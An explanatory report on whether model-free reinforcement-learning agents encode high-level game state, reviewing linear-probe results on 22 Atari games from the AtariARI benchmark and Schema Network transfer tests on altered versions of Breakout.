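# Do model-free reinforcement-learning agents encode high-level state?

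## What is the claim, and what would count as encoding high-level state?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Since 2013 researchers have trained agents that use deep neural networks, often with only the pixels of old video games as input, and by 2020 the best agents had passed human scores across the standard set of Atari games. A high score doesn't show what the network has learned, because it could come from representing something like a list of objects and their positions, such as a ball and a paddle, or from responding to visual cues that merely tend to accompany good moves. In 2019 a group of researchers in Montreal and at Microsoft suggested that one large family of agents, called model-free agents, has trouble representing objects in this way.

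### Learning Pong from reward

Pong is one of the simplest Atari games. Two paddles, one on each side of the screen, move up and down to hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and a short built-in program controls the other. At every step the agent receives an observation, which is a frame of 160 by 210 pixels with no label identifying the ball, and picks an action (up, down or stay). The reward is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it and 0 otherwise. The game ends when one side has 21 points.

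Since most actions earn nothing at once, the agent aims at the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point won sixty steps from now adds about 0.55 to the present return. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a probability for each action given the observation. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a situation if it keeps to its policy. In Pong the value is high when the ball is about to slip past the opponent, and low when it is about to slip past the agent.

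In the classic definitions from the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a model-free method learns a controller without learning a model, while a model-based method learns a model and uses it to derive a controller. A model here predicts what the environment will do next, such as where the ball and paddles will be, given the current frame of a game and the action "up". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-free methods into those that learn values and act on them and those that adjust the policy directly. DQN, the algorithm that brought deep networks to Atari games, learns the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value. PPO and A3C, two other standard algorithms, train a policy.

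"Model-free" describes how an agent is trained, so its network may still end up containing something that works like a model. Usage also varies in borderline cases. Echchahed and Castro call an agent model-free if it chooses its actions without an explicit model, even if it was also trained to predict future frames. The 2019 claim needs a narrower definition, in which the agent gets no training in predicting how the game will change, because such training might itself cause the network to encode objects.

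In a typical agent, a stack of layers called the encoder turns the pixels of each frame into a vector of numbers called features. Two output layers, called heads, take the same features as input. The policy head outputs the action probabilities, and the value head outputs the expected return. In the PPO agent behind the 2019 claim, each head is a single linear layer, so it can only compute weighted sums of the features.

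Training such an agent works roughly as follows. The agent plays for a while. Where the return turned out better than the value head had predicted, an update makes the chosen action more likely, and where it turned out worse, less likely:

θ ← θ + α (G_t − V(s_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here θ is the network's weights, α the step size, V the value function and π the policy. PPO adds a limit on how far one round of updates can move the policy. The value head learns to predict returns more accurately. Only the gradients from the policy and value objectives train the encoder. So if its features contain the ball's position, either that information helped the agent choose actions or predict returns, or the layers happened to preserve it.

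### Where the claim comes from

The claim is one sentence in Appendix E of *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), which mainly proposes a way to train encoders without reward. In that appendix, Anand, Racah and colleagues also tested the features of PPO agents and found that these did poorly against the paper's baselines. They added that two earlier papers "have also argued that model-free agents have trouble encoding high level state information", then called their own results "preliminary" and asked for a thorough investigation across other policies and models.

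Anand and colleagues use "high-level" to mean things such as agents, enemies, objects and the score, as opposed to the texture of the background. For Pong, whose screen has 33,600 pixels, they list six variables: the position of each paddle, the two coordinates of the ball, and the two scores.

The three papers offer different kinds of evidence. Anand and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the state variables from the features. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, moved A3C agents to altered versions of Breakout without further training and compared game scores. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, also compared scores, on tasks built from natural images and on games with video playing in the background.

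Neither of the two earlier groups examined what the features encoded. Kansky and colleagues were criticizing the design of model-free deep reinforcement learning when they wrote that it "makes no assumptions about the structure of the domain". Zhang and colleagues inferred from performance that end-to-end training does not yet succeed at "implicitly learning visual comprehension". The sentence in Appendix E turns both points into a claim about what a network encodes. That claim may be right, but it goes further than either group did.

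### Four readings of "encode"

At least four things could count as encoding the position of the ball, and each needs its own test.

| Reading | Question to ask in Pong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Can any decoder, however complex, recover the ball's position from the features? | A flexible decoder, such as a second neural network |
| It is easy to read | Do weighted sums of the features give the position? | A linear probe |
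| The policy uses it | Does the paddle move differently if someone alters the ball's position inside the features? | A causal intervention |
| It supports behaviour in a changed task | Does the agent still return the ball when something else in the game is different? | A transfer test without retraining |

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the agent's features. A deterministic network's features cannot contain information that its input lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes this point about language models, and it applies equally here. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, which is one reason Atari agents often receive several recent frames at once. When the input does contain the information, presence is easy to satisfy. Even the raw screen contains the ball's position, and no one would say that the screen understands Pong. People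 usually want to know whether the encoder has processed the screen so that a simple method can recover the position. Anand and colleagues call this property "explicitness" and measure it by how well a linear transformation recovers each variable.

To show that the policy uses the information, a researcher has to interfere with the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two ways of doing so. Amnesic probing takes the direction w along which a probe reads some property and deletes that component from the feature vector h:

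h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting a component makes behaviour worse, the component mattered. Activation patching instead copies a component's activation from one situation into another. For example, one could copy it from a frame with the ball near the top into a frame with the ball near the bottom, and watch whether the paddle goes up. Both methods have limitations. Behaviour may not get worse after a deletion because the network holds a second copy of the information, and a clumsy deletion may damage other parts of the network.

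A transfer test is the most demanding, and its failures are the hardest to interpret, because it tests the encoder and the heads together. An agent could fail even though its encoder represents the ball perfectly, because its policy head has only learned what to do in the old game.

Pong shows how much these readings can differ. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good proxy for the ball's. According to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, PPO agents learn to exploit this, even though importance maps (pictures of which parts of the screen weigh in the agent's decision) highlight the ball and both paddles alike. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a DQN agent that completely outplayed the opponent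 but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), an agent trained against a paddle that always tracked the ball did no better than random moves against one that tracked it only part of the time.

A linear probe for the ball's height may well succeed on such an agent's features, because they carry the height of the opponent's paddle, which predicts the ball's height in ordinary play. The agent then seems to pass the test of easy reading, but it fails the transfer test completely.

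Conversely, an agent can play well without its features revealing more about the state to a linear probe than an untrained network's do. Anand and colleagues found this with a Pong agent that won by the full 21 points. Winning at Pong may not require tracking the ball. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time seemed to attend to very little besides its own paddle while it lined up a shot, and not to the ball. The paper attributes this to the game being deterministic, which gave the agent little need to watch. The maps for this agent and the DQN agent differ on whether the ball matters. This may reflect a difference between the agents, but either way it is a reason not to rely too heavily on such maps.

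### Linear probes and their limits

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on many inputs and records two things for each: the feature vector h and the true value of the variable in question. A simple classifier then learns to predict the second from the first,

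ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The test uses inputs that the probe has not seen. In the Atari case every state variable is one byte of the game's memory, so the probe computes a score for each of 256 possible values and picks the highest. Anand and colleagues report results as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the probe's answers of a given kind are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds).

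A probe's score means little without something to compare it to. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. One comparison is the score a classifier would get by always giving the most common answer. A network trained directly on the labels can serve as a ceiling. The most instructive baseline for the present question is a random encoder, an untrained network with the same architecture. Its layers still pass on a scrambled version of the image, and probes can often read a surprising amount from it. If probes do no better on the trained agent's features, they give no evidence that training contributed to what they found.

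Another control tests whether the probe has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang, who worked on language, trained probes on random labels as well as real ones and called the difference in accuracy "selectivity". In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes for an object's colour in six language models had the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. But there were only about eight colours, and probes trained on control labels did as well or better, so the investigators discarded all six results. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build such control tasks for properties other than those of single words, so for game states the random encoder is the main control.

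Accuracy can also hide how hard it is to read the labels from the features. Voita and Titov proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. In an example from their work in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the real and random labels gave similar accuracies, 97.5% and 91.9%, but needed 85 and 470 kilobits. Ease of reading is a matter of degree, and the threshold for "encoded" is partly a choice.

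A probe's low accuracy does not show that the information is missing from the network. Belinkov quotes researchers who inferred absence from low accuracy, and Barez and colleagues list this inference among the improper uses of probing. The simplest reason it fails is that the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Suppose two features are each either +1 or −1, and the ball is in the upper half of the screen exactly when they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone gives any information about which half the ball is in, and no linear rule on the pair is right in every case. But the product of the two features is +1 when the ball is in the upper half and −1 when it is not.

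A probe may also fail because it is applied to the wrong layer, since an earlier layer can encode a position that the last layer no longer does. Or its target may be too precise. Predicting the ball's exact height out of 256 values is much harder than telling whether the ball is above or below the paddle. Activity can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little from it. In a vision model trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activity from which probes recovered little about the count, yet patching that activity flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from activity that no longer affected the answer.

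Adi and colleagues put the claim more carefully than the other passages Belinkov quotes. They wrote that if a probe fails, the property is not encoded, or at least not in a way that is useful given how the representation is likely to be used. This qualification is somewhat relevant to the PPO agents of Anand and colleagues. Their policy head is linear, so it cannot extract a ball position from the features if no linear probe can. But the head may not need the position. Choosing between up and down requires only a number that favours one or the other, and the encoder may already have computed that number and discarded the ball's position.

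## What did probes of trained agents find in 22 Atari games?

Anand and colleagues' evidence for the claim about model-free agents is one table in an appendix. In that table, linear probes read the state of 22 Atari games less well, on average, from the features of trained PPO agents than from those of an untrained encoder.

### Labels from the console's memory

Training a probe requires correct labels for every frame, and labelling thousands of frames by hand would take far too long. On the Atari 2600, the labels can be taken from the console's 128 bytes of working memory, where a game's program has to store information such as the ball's coordinates, the score or the current room. An emulator gives access to every byte but doesn't show what each one represents. For many games, hobbyists had published the program code with comments. Anand and colleagues used these listings to find and check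 the important variables in 22 games, and released the result as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), which supplies the labels along with each frame.

By the paper's count, there are 308 labelled variables of five kinds. Of these, 39 give the agent's position, 27 give the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, and 124 give the positions of other moving objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Another 49 are scores, clocks, lives and other displays. The remaining 70 are miscellaneous, and nearly half record whether particular blocks in Breakout are still standing. Pitfall has only five variables and Asteroids has 41.

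For the PPO table, a trained PPO agent played each game, taking a random action one time in five to add variety. The researchers dropped variables that hardly changed and made sure that no test frame also appeared in the training set. Each probe was trained on 35,000 frames, with 5,000 more used to decide when to stop training and 10,000 for testing. Its input was the encoder's 256 features, which are also the input to the PPO agent's policy and value heads.

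### The encoders in the comparison

The paper's main proposal is a training method called ST-DIM, for Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax, which uses no rewards and no labels. It takes two successive frames and turns the first into a single vector φ(x_t). From the second it takes a grid of local vectors φ_{m,n}(x_{t+1}), each computed from a patch about a sixteenth the size of the screen. The encoder must then pick out the patch that really came next from a batch that also contains the same patch at other moments of play. For the patch at position (m, n) the loss is

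−log [ exp(φ(x_t)ᵀ W φ_{m,n}(x_{t+1})) / Σ_{x*} exp(φ(x_t)ᵀ W φ_{m,n}(x*)) ]

where W is a learned matrix and the sum runs over all the candidate frames x*. The loss is small when the true successor gets a much higher score than the others. Training adds this up over every patch, along with a second loss that compares patches with patches.

Working patch by patch helps the encoder capture small objects. If the ball is in the top left patch, φ(x_t) has to include that information, or the encoder will confuse this moment with others when the ball was elsewhere. When a method reconstructs the whole screen instead, leaving out a ball of a few pixels barely increases its error.

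Anand and colleagues compared ST-DIM with several alternatives. The scores below are means over the 22 games, on frames from the PPO agents' play.

| Source of the features | Training | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | None; always gives the most common value | 0.11 |
| PPO agent | Reward | 0.27 |
| Random encoder | None | 0.38 |
| VAE (variational autoencoder) | Compress a frame and redraw it | 0.38 |
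| Pixel prediction | Predict the pixels of the next frame | 0.54 |
| CPC (contrastive predictive coding) | Recognise the features of a later frame among others | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM | Match patches of successive frames | 0.62 |
| Supervised | The labels themselves | 0.78 |

All the encoders share one base design, a convolutional network that takes a full-size greyscale frame and outputs 256 numbers. A network of this design can therefore hold far more of the state in linearly readable form than the PPO agents' networks did, so the difference is more likely due to training than to architecture.

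### The table game by game

The PPO features score below the random encoder in 20 of the 22 games, tie with it in Asteroids, and beat it in Tennis. The table below sorts the games by the difference between the two published scores.

| Game | Agent's mean reward | Majority | Random encoder | PPO features | ST-DIM | Supervised | PPO minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 | +0.41 |
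| Asteroids | 489,862 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Q*bert | 30,590 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| Berzerk | 1,913 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Demon Attack | 428,165 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Yars' Revenge | 5,520 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,588 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
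| Space Invaders | 2,892.5 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Freeway | 33.5 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| H.E.R.O. | 44,999 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.96 | −0.12 |
| Bowling | 29.8 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.13 |
| Frostbite | 3,561 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.14 |
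| River Raid | 20,632 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.59 | −0.15 |
| Video Pinball | 356,362 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.79 | −0.15 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.92 | −0.16 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Venture | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.69 | −0.24 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.61 |

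Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Venture and Pitfall have four of the five largest gaps, and the agent's reward in each was zero or negative. Anand and colleagues list the rewards in a separate table and do not relate them to the gaps, so the averages here were calculated for this report from their numbers. The PPO features fall short of the random encoder by an average of 0.35 in these four games, compared with 0.09 in the 17 games with positive reward.

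Part of the contrast comes from the random encoder, which also scores higher in the four games (0.53 against 0.35), leaving more room for a drop. It is fairer to compare how much of the random encoder's lead over the majority guess the PPO features keep, which is about two thirds in the 17 games and about a tenth in the four. In Montezuma's Revenge they do slightly worse than the majority guess, so a linear probe can recover almost none of the labelled state. Without any reward, training does little to preserve any particular feature, so an agent that never meets a reward is a poor example of what model-free learning typically produces. Without the four games, the overall gap shrinks from about 0.11 to about 0.06.

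Tennis is an obvious exception to the split, since the agent also finished below zero there. Including it with the other four games lowers their average shortfall to 0.20. But there is a reason to keep it separate, because a Tennis agent loses a point of reward for every point it loses in the game, so a losing agent still gets plenty of feedback. The Tennis result is strange in any case. The PPO features, at 0.66, beat even the supervised encoder, which is meant to be the upper bound, and so do three of the methods that learn without labels (pixel prediction, CPC and ST-DIM). The paper doesn't explain this, and the Tennis result is weak evidence either way.

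A high reward doesn't guarantee readable features either. The Boxing agent won by 93 points on average, but its features fell 0.18 short. The split also depends on four games that stand out only once the results are known.

The paper breaks down the other encoders' scores by kind of variable but not the PPO agent's. The random encoder's breakdown nevertheless helps narrow down which variables the PPO features fail on. On small objects, the random encoder scores 0.13, barely above the majority guess at 0.10. Its lead is much larger on scores and other displays (0.44 against 0.05), large objects (0.47 against 0.14), the agent's own position (0.34 against 0.11) and miscellaneous variables (0.53 against 0.19). Since the random encoder barely beats the majority guess on small objects such as balls and missiles, the PPO features can't, on average, have fallen far below it there. Most of the shortfall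 must lie elsewhere, and some of it may be in displays such as the score, which an agent can often ignore without playing any worse. This weakens the table as evidence that reward training destroys information about objects, but leaves open whether such training adds any.

### A perfect score in Pong

The PPO agent won 21–0 at Pong, but probes of its features reached an F1 score of only 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the random encoder and 0.79 for ST-DIM, which used the same base encoder. The paper also lists no frame stacking among its settings. If that applied to the PPO agents too, this one played from single frames, which don't show the ball's direction.

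Some of the puzzle comes from the scoring. The probe treats the 256 values of a byte as unrelated categories, so if the answer is 101, a guess of 100 is as wrong as a guess of 7. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be at any of 160 heights, and a probe's error is equally likely to be any whole number of pixels from −4 to +4. The probe would explain 99.7% of the variance in height (an R² of 0.997) but name the exact height only one time in nine. By the paper's measure, it would score about as badly as the PPO features. The probe also has few examples of each category to learn from, since 35,000 frames divided among 160 heights is roughly 220 per height.

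The random encoder's score of 0.10 is also a poor measure of the information in its features, because agents can win at Pong with features of this kind. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes PPO agents that kept their encoders random and trained only the layers after them. They finished with Pong scores between +16 and +20, though they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. The comparison with the 2019 table is loose because these agents received four frames at once and had 3,136 features, while the 2019 probes had 256.

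Norton traces much of the delay to Pong's bright, mostly unchanging background, which makes the encoder's outputs large compared with how much they vary. Once Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame, the agents learned about as fast as ordinary ones. The 2019 probes, which learned by small steps, might have had similar difficulty with raw random features. If so, the random baseline in Pong is too low, and the PPO features would fall short of a corrected baseline by more than 0.01.

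Strict scoring can't fully explain the PPO features' low scores, because ST-DIM and the supervised encoder scored 0.79 and 0.87 on the same test. Any information the PPO features contained about the ball and paddles was either too coarse for this test or not linearly readable.

A winning policy may need very few active units. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) describes an agent that learned a deterministic version of Pong with only three active units out of 64 in the layer after its random encoder. In Norton's analysis, some of these units separate the possible actions and others track the expected return, which they predict with an R² of 0.993. A linear probe can't recover six independent state variables from three numbers, so a probe for the full state would do badly on that layer however well the agent played.

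This agent is an extreme case, since agents that trained their encoders in the usual way kept at least 58 of the 64 units active in Pong. Norton first took the small number of active units as a sign of the game's simplicity, but later withdrew that conclusion because subtracting the average screen raised the count to about 60 in the same game. The agent still shows that a policy can work with just action preferences and a value estimate, even when most of the state is lost before it chooses an action.

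*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard DQN agent that perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the court, which the built-in opponent can't return. An agent that has found such a shot needs to know where to stand for it, and may need to know little else.

### One layer, one algorithm, imperfect labels

The probes looked only at the last layer before the heads, so they show what the heads can use but are poor evidence of what the network computed earlier. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the choice of layer can matter a lot in a different kind of network. It used regression on AtariARI's labels to probe every layer of two models that learn to simulate Atari games. In one of them, DIAMOND, linear probes could not read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout from the early stages (R² as low as −1.45, worse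 than always guessing the average). R² reached 0.81 in the middle of the network and fell to −0.27 in a later stage, where a small nonlinear probe still got 0.91. Someone who had tried only a linear probe on that later stage would have wrongly concluded that DIAMOND no longer encoded the ball's position.

The same study found that ball positions in Pong are easy to read from networks that learn to predict frames, with a linear R² of 0.97 and 0.98 for the two models, so the Pong labels are sound enough. The study's random baseline is harder to trust. An untrained model gave an R² of −1.14 for the paddle's position in Breakout, while a regression on the raw pixels gave 0.999. Yet three of Norton's agents scored between 221 and 351 in Breakout with random encoders, which would be hard without some information about the paddle. A random baseline's performance therefore seems to depend heavily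 on how it is built and fitted. The main comparison in the 2019 table has the same weakness, although its PPO agents and random encoder at least had the same base network, frames and kind of probe.

The labels have known defects. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a rival tool that lists the objects on screen. The paper notes that AtariARI gives raw memory values, which can differ from screen positions because many games shift an object by a fixed offset before drawing it, and some store one position as a grid square plus a distance from that square. It also reports that AtariARI supplies all the information needed to play in only 16 of its 22 games.

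These defects do not explain why PPO features do worse than random ones. A fixed offset makes no difference to a classifier that treats each value as a separate category. A position split over two bytes is harder to read from any encoder's features, which may be one reason why even the supervised encoder reaches only 0.59 in River Raid. Missing labels limit what the table covers.

A more serious limitation is that the table covers few agents. It has one row per game, with no error bars, for one algorithm with one set of settings. Even the length of training is uncertain, because the main text gives 50 million timesteps and the appendix gives 50 million frames. Each action lasted four frames, so the two figures differ by a factor of four. Deep reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, so the small gaps in games such as Q*bert or Berzerk could easily change sign with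 another agent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, which holds in 20 of the 22 games.

### Later probes of other agents

Since the 2019 table, nobody seems to have probed PPO or DQN agents layer by layer across many Atari games and compared the results with a random encoder. The closest later studies each probed only one layer.

In *Reasoning-Modulated Representations*, Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers to predict individual bits of the console's memory from the internal features of Agent57, a DeepMind agent that outperformed the human benchmark on Atari. They did the same for C-SWM, an encoder that learns without reward by predicting how each action will change its own features. Agent57 scored lower in all 24 games, averaging 0.53 against C-SWM's 0.70. The gap was wide in Pong (0.39 against 0.75) and almost zero in Berzerk. The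 researchers suggest that an agent trained to maximise reward keeps information about what it can control and filters out the background.

This agrees with the 2019 table, but without a random encoder for comparison, it can't show whether training made Agent57's features better or worse than an untrained network's. The C-SWM probes also took 8,192 numbers as input, an advantage if Agent57's feature vector was smaller. Agent57's highest score, 0.74, is in Montezuma's Revenge, where the PPO agent earned no reward and had its least readable features. This fits the split by reward, but it is only suggestive because the two studies use different measures.

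The only result for DQN comes from Pong. He et al. tried to predict where the ball would land on the agent's side of the court from the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. For a standard DQN agent, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.41, with a typical error of about 17 pixels on a court 82 pixels high. The R² was higher, at 0.55 and 0.57, for two agents that had trained against earlier versions of themselves, even though they had much less training.

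So a model-free agent's last layer can carry a fair amount of information about the ball's future path, and a more demanding opponent seems to increase it. However, this test also lacked a random baseline, and its frames came from the last 30 steps before the ball arrived, when a competent agent is already moving its paddle to meet it. The paddle's height might then predict the landing point fairly well, without any feature for the ball.

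Most later users of AtariARI have used it to compare self-supervised encoders rather than to study reward-trained agents. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023), for example, tests a new method on 19 of the games with frames from random play, which earlier work had found more favourable for such methods. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022) does not use the benchmark because it covers only 22 of 62 games and requires full-size frames. The objection about frame size seems too strong, since Zhang used the labels with frames of 64 by 64 pixels, but it may help explain why so few people have applied the labels to standard agents, which usually take frames smaller than full size.

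### Do readable state variables help an agent play?

AtariARI is based on the assumption that features which capture the state will be useful for control. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They pretrained around ten encoders with self-supervised methods, froze them and trained an agent on top of each for 100,000 steps. They then checked whether ranking the encoders by probe score gave the same order as ranking them by the agents' game scores.

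For AtariARI's labels, the rank correlation with game scores was 0.527, where 1 would mean identical orders. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A much simpler probe, which predicted only whether the current state brought a reward, had a higher correlation of 0.782. The comparison used the four games in both benchmarks: Boxing, Seaquest, Frostbite and Demon Attack.

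With so few games and encoders, the difference between the two correlations could be partly chance, and a correlation of 0.527 hardly shows that state variables are useless. Also, none of the encoders came from an agent trained on reward alone. But the result still matters for interpreting a low AtariARI score. A PPO agent's value head already trains the encoder to do something close to predicting immediate reward. The PPO agents' features might therefore have done well on a reward probe while doing badly on the labels from game memory, and Anand and colleagues tested only the memory labels.

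## What did the Schema Network experiments show about model-free agents?

Kansky and colleagues ran their transfer tests on Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks, which vanish when hit. When the paddle was a few pixels higher than in training, model-free agents averaged between 1 and 11 points, while the Schema Network, a model-based agent that the group designed, averaged 41. How much this shows about the model-free agents depends partly on what the group built into the Schema Network.

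### Entities, schemas and self-transitions

A Schema Network takes a list of entities as input instead of an image. All entities share one set of attributes, each with the value 0 or 1. In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object was a separate entity, with 53 attributes for the parts it could belong to: 21 for bricks, 30 for the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. The network also represents position with binary attributes, one for each possible position.

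What the network learns is a set of schemas. A schema is a small rule that predicts either that one attribute will be 1 at the next step or that a reward will arrive. Its preconditions can be attributes of nearby entities or an action by the agent. It becomes active only if all of them hold, so it works as a logical AND. A simplified schema for the ball meeting the paddle would be

φ₁ = AND(ball moving down, paddle directly below ball)

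and it predicts that the ball will be moving up at the next step. When a falling ball is just above the paddle, φ₁ = 1 × 1 = 1 and the network predicts a bounce. When the paddle is off to one side, φ₁ = 1 × 0 = 0.

A ball may also be moving up for another reason, for example because it was already doing so and the space above it was empty. That is a second schema, φ₂. The network combines all the schemas that predict the same attribute with a logical OR,

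OR(φ₁, φ₂, …) = 1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)…

which equals 1 if at least one of them is active.

Most objects stay put from one step to the next, and a separate rule for every stationary brick would be wasteful. A "self-transition" deals with them. If s is the present value of a position attribute, and φ₁ to φ_k are the schemas that would move the entity away from that position, then

Λ = AND(not φ₁, …, not φ_k, s)

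so the entity stays where it is unless some schema predicts a move. The full prediction for a position is the OR of Λ and all the schemas that predict an arrival there.

Each schema is a template that the network applies at every place and time. The rule for the bounce requires the paddle to be "directly below the ball", which is a relation between two entities, so it works anywhere on the screen. The network doesn't have to relearn anything if someone raises the paddle. Much of its success in the tests comes from this property, which is built into the design rather than learned.

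### Learning the rules and planning with them

To learn schemas, the agent first turns its experience into a table. Each row x_n lists the attributes of one entity and its neighbours at one moment, and y_n records whether the attribute being predicted was 1 at the next moment. The best set of schemas would make few prediction errors and use few preconditions, but finding it exactly is NP-hard and impractical for all but very small games. Kansky and colleagues therefore add schemas one at a time using linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints.

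Let w be a vector with a 1 for each precondition in a candidate schema and a 0 elsewhere. Then (1 − x_n)·w counts the preconditions that fail in example n, and the schema is active when the count is zero. The algorithm picks an example that no schema yet predicts, requires a count of zero there, and solves

minimise Σ (1 − x_n)·w over all n with y_n = 1

subject to (1 − x_n)·w ≥ 1 for all n with y_n = 0

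The constraint rules out false alarms, and the sum favours schemas that cover many true cases. A second linear program then removes unnecessary preconditions. Suppose the paddle happened to be moving left in the chosen example of a bounce. The first solution might include the action "left" as a precondition, and the second would drop it if the other preconditions were enough to exclude false alarms. The algorithm then moves on to the examples that remain unpredicted, and stops when it reaches a preset number of schemas.

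Reward is only one more variable to predict in this process, but the agent also uses it to choose actions. The planner first runs the schemas forward to find which rewards might be reachable within a fixed number of steps. This pass can include unreachable rewards, because it can treat the ball as being in two places at once. So the planner takes the earliest reward that looks reachable, assumes it happens, and searches backward for actions that would produce it.

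For example, for a brick to break at step 20, the ball must be next to it at step 19. That may require a bounce at step 8, which requires the paddle to be under the ball at step 7, which in turn requires the action "left" at steps 4 to 6. If the search fails, the planner tries the next reward. Once it has a plan, it tries to avoid as many negative rewards as it can, such as the penalty for dropping the ball. The agent replans after acting, so it has no stored policy that a new layout could make outdated.

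### Scores on the altered games

The experiments mainly compared Schema Networks with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which the researchers considered the best of its family of model-free methods. The A3C agents trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. The Schema Networks trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version, Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to them. All agents then played four altered games without further training. One version of A3C received only the image. Another also received 34 extra channels, or image layers, that marked what each pixel belonged to. Four marked shapes such as bricks, balls and walls, and 30 marked the parts of the paddle.

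The table gives the average score per game, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Game | What changed | A3C, image only | A3C, image plus entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing for A3C; a larger board for the Schema Network | Not reported | Not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
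| Middle wall | A wall in the middle of the screen blocks some shots | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | The block of bricks jumps to a random place when hit | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

Players gain points when the ball hits a brick and lose points when it falls past the paddle. The best possible score in the juggling game is therefore zero, according to the notes to Vicarious' *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the public release of the test games. The Schema Network almost reached that score.

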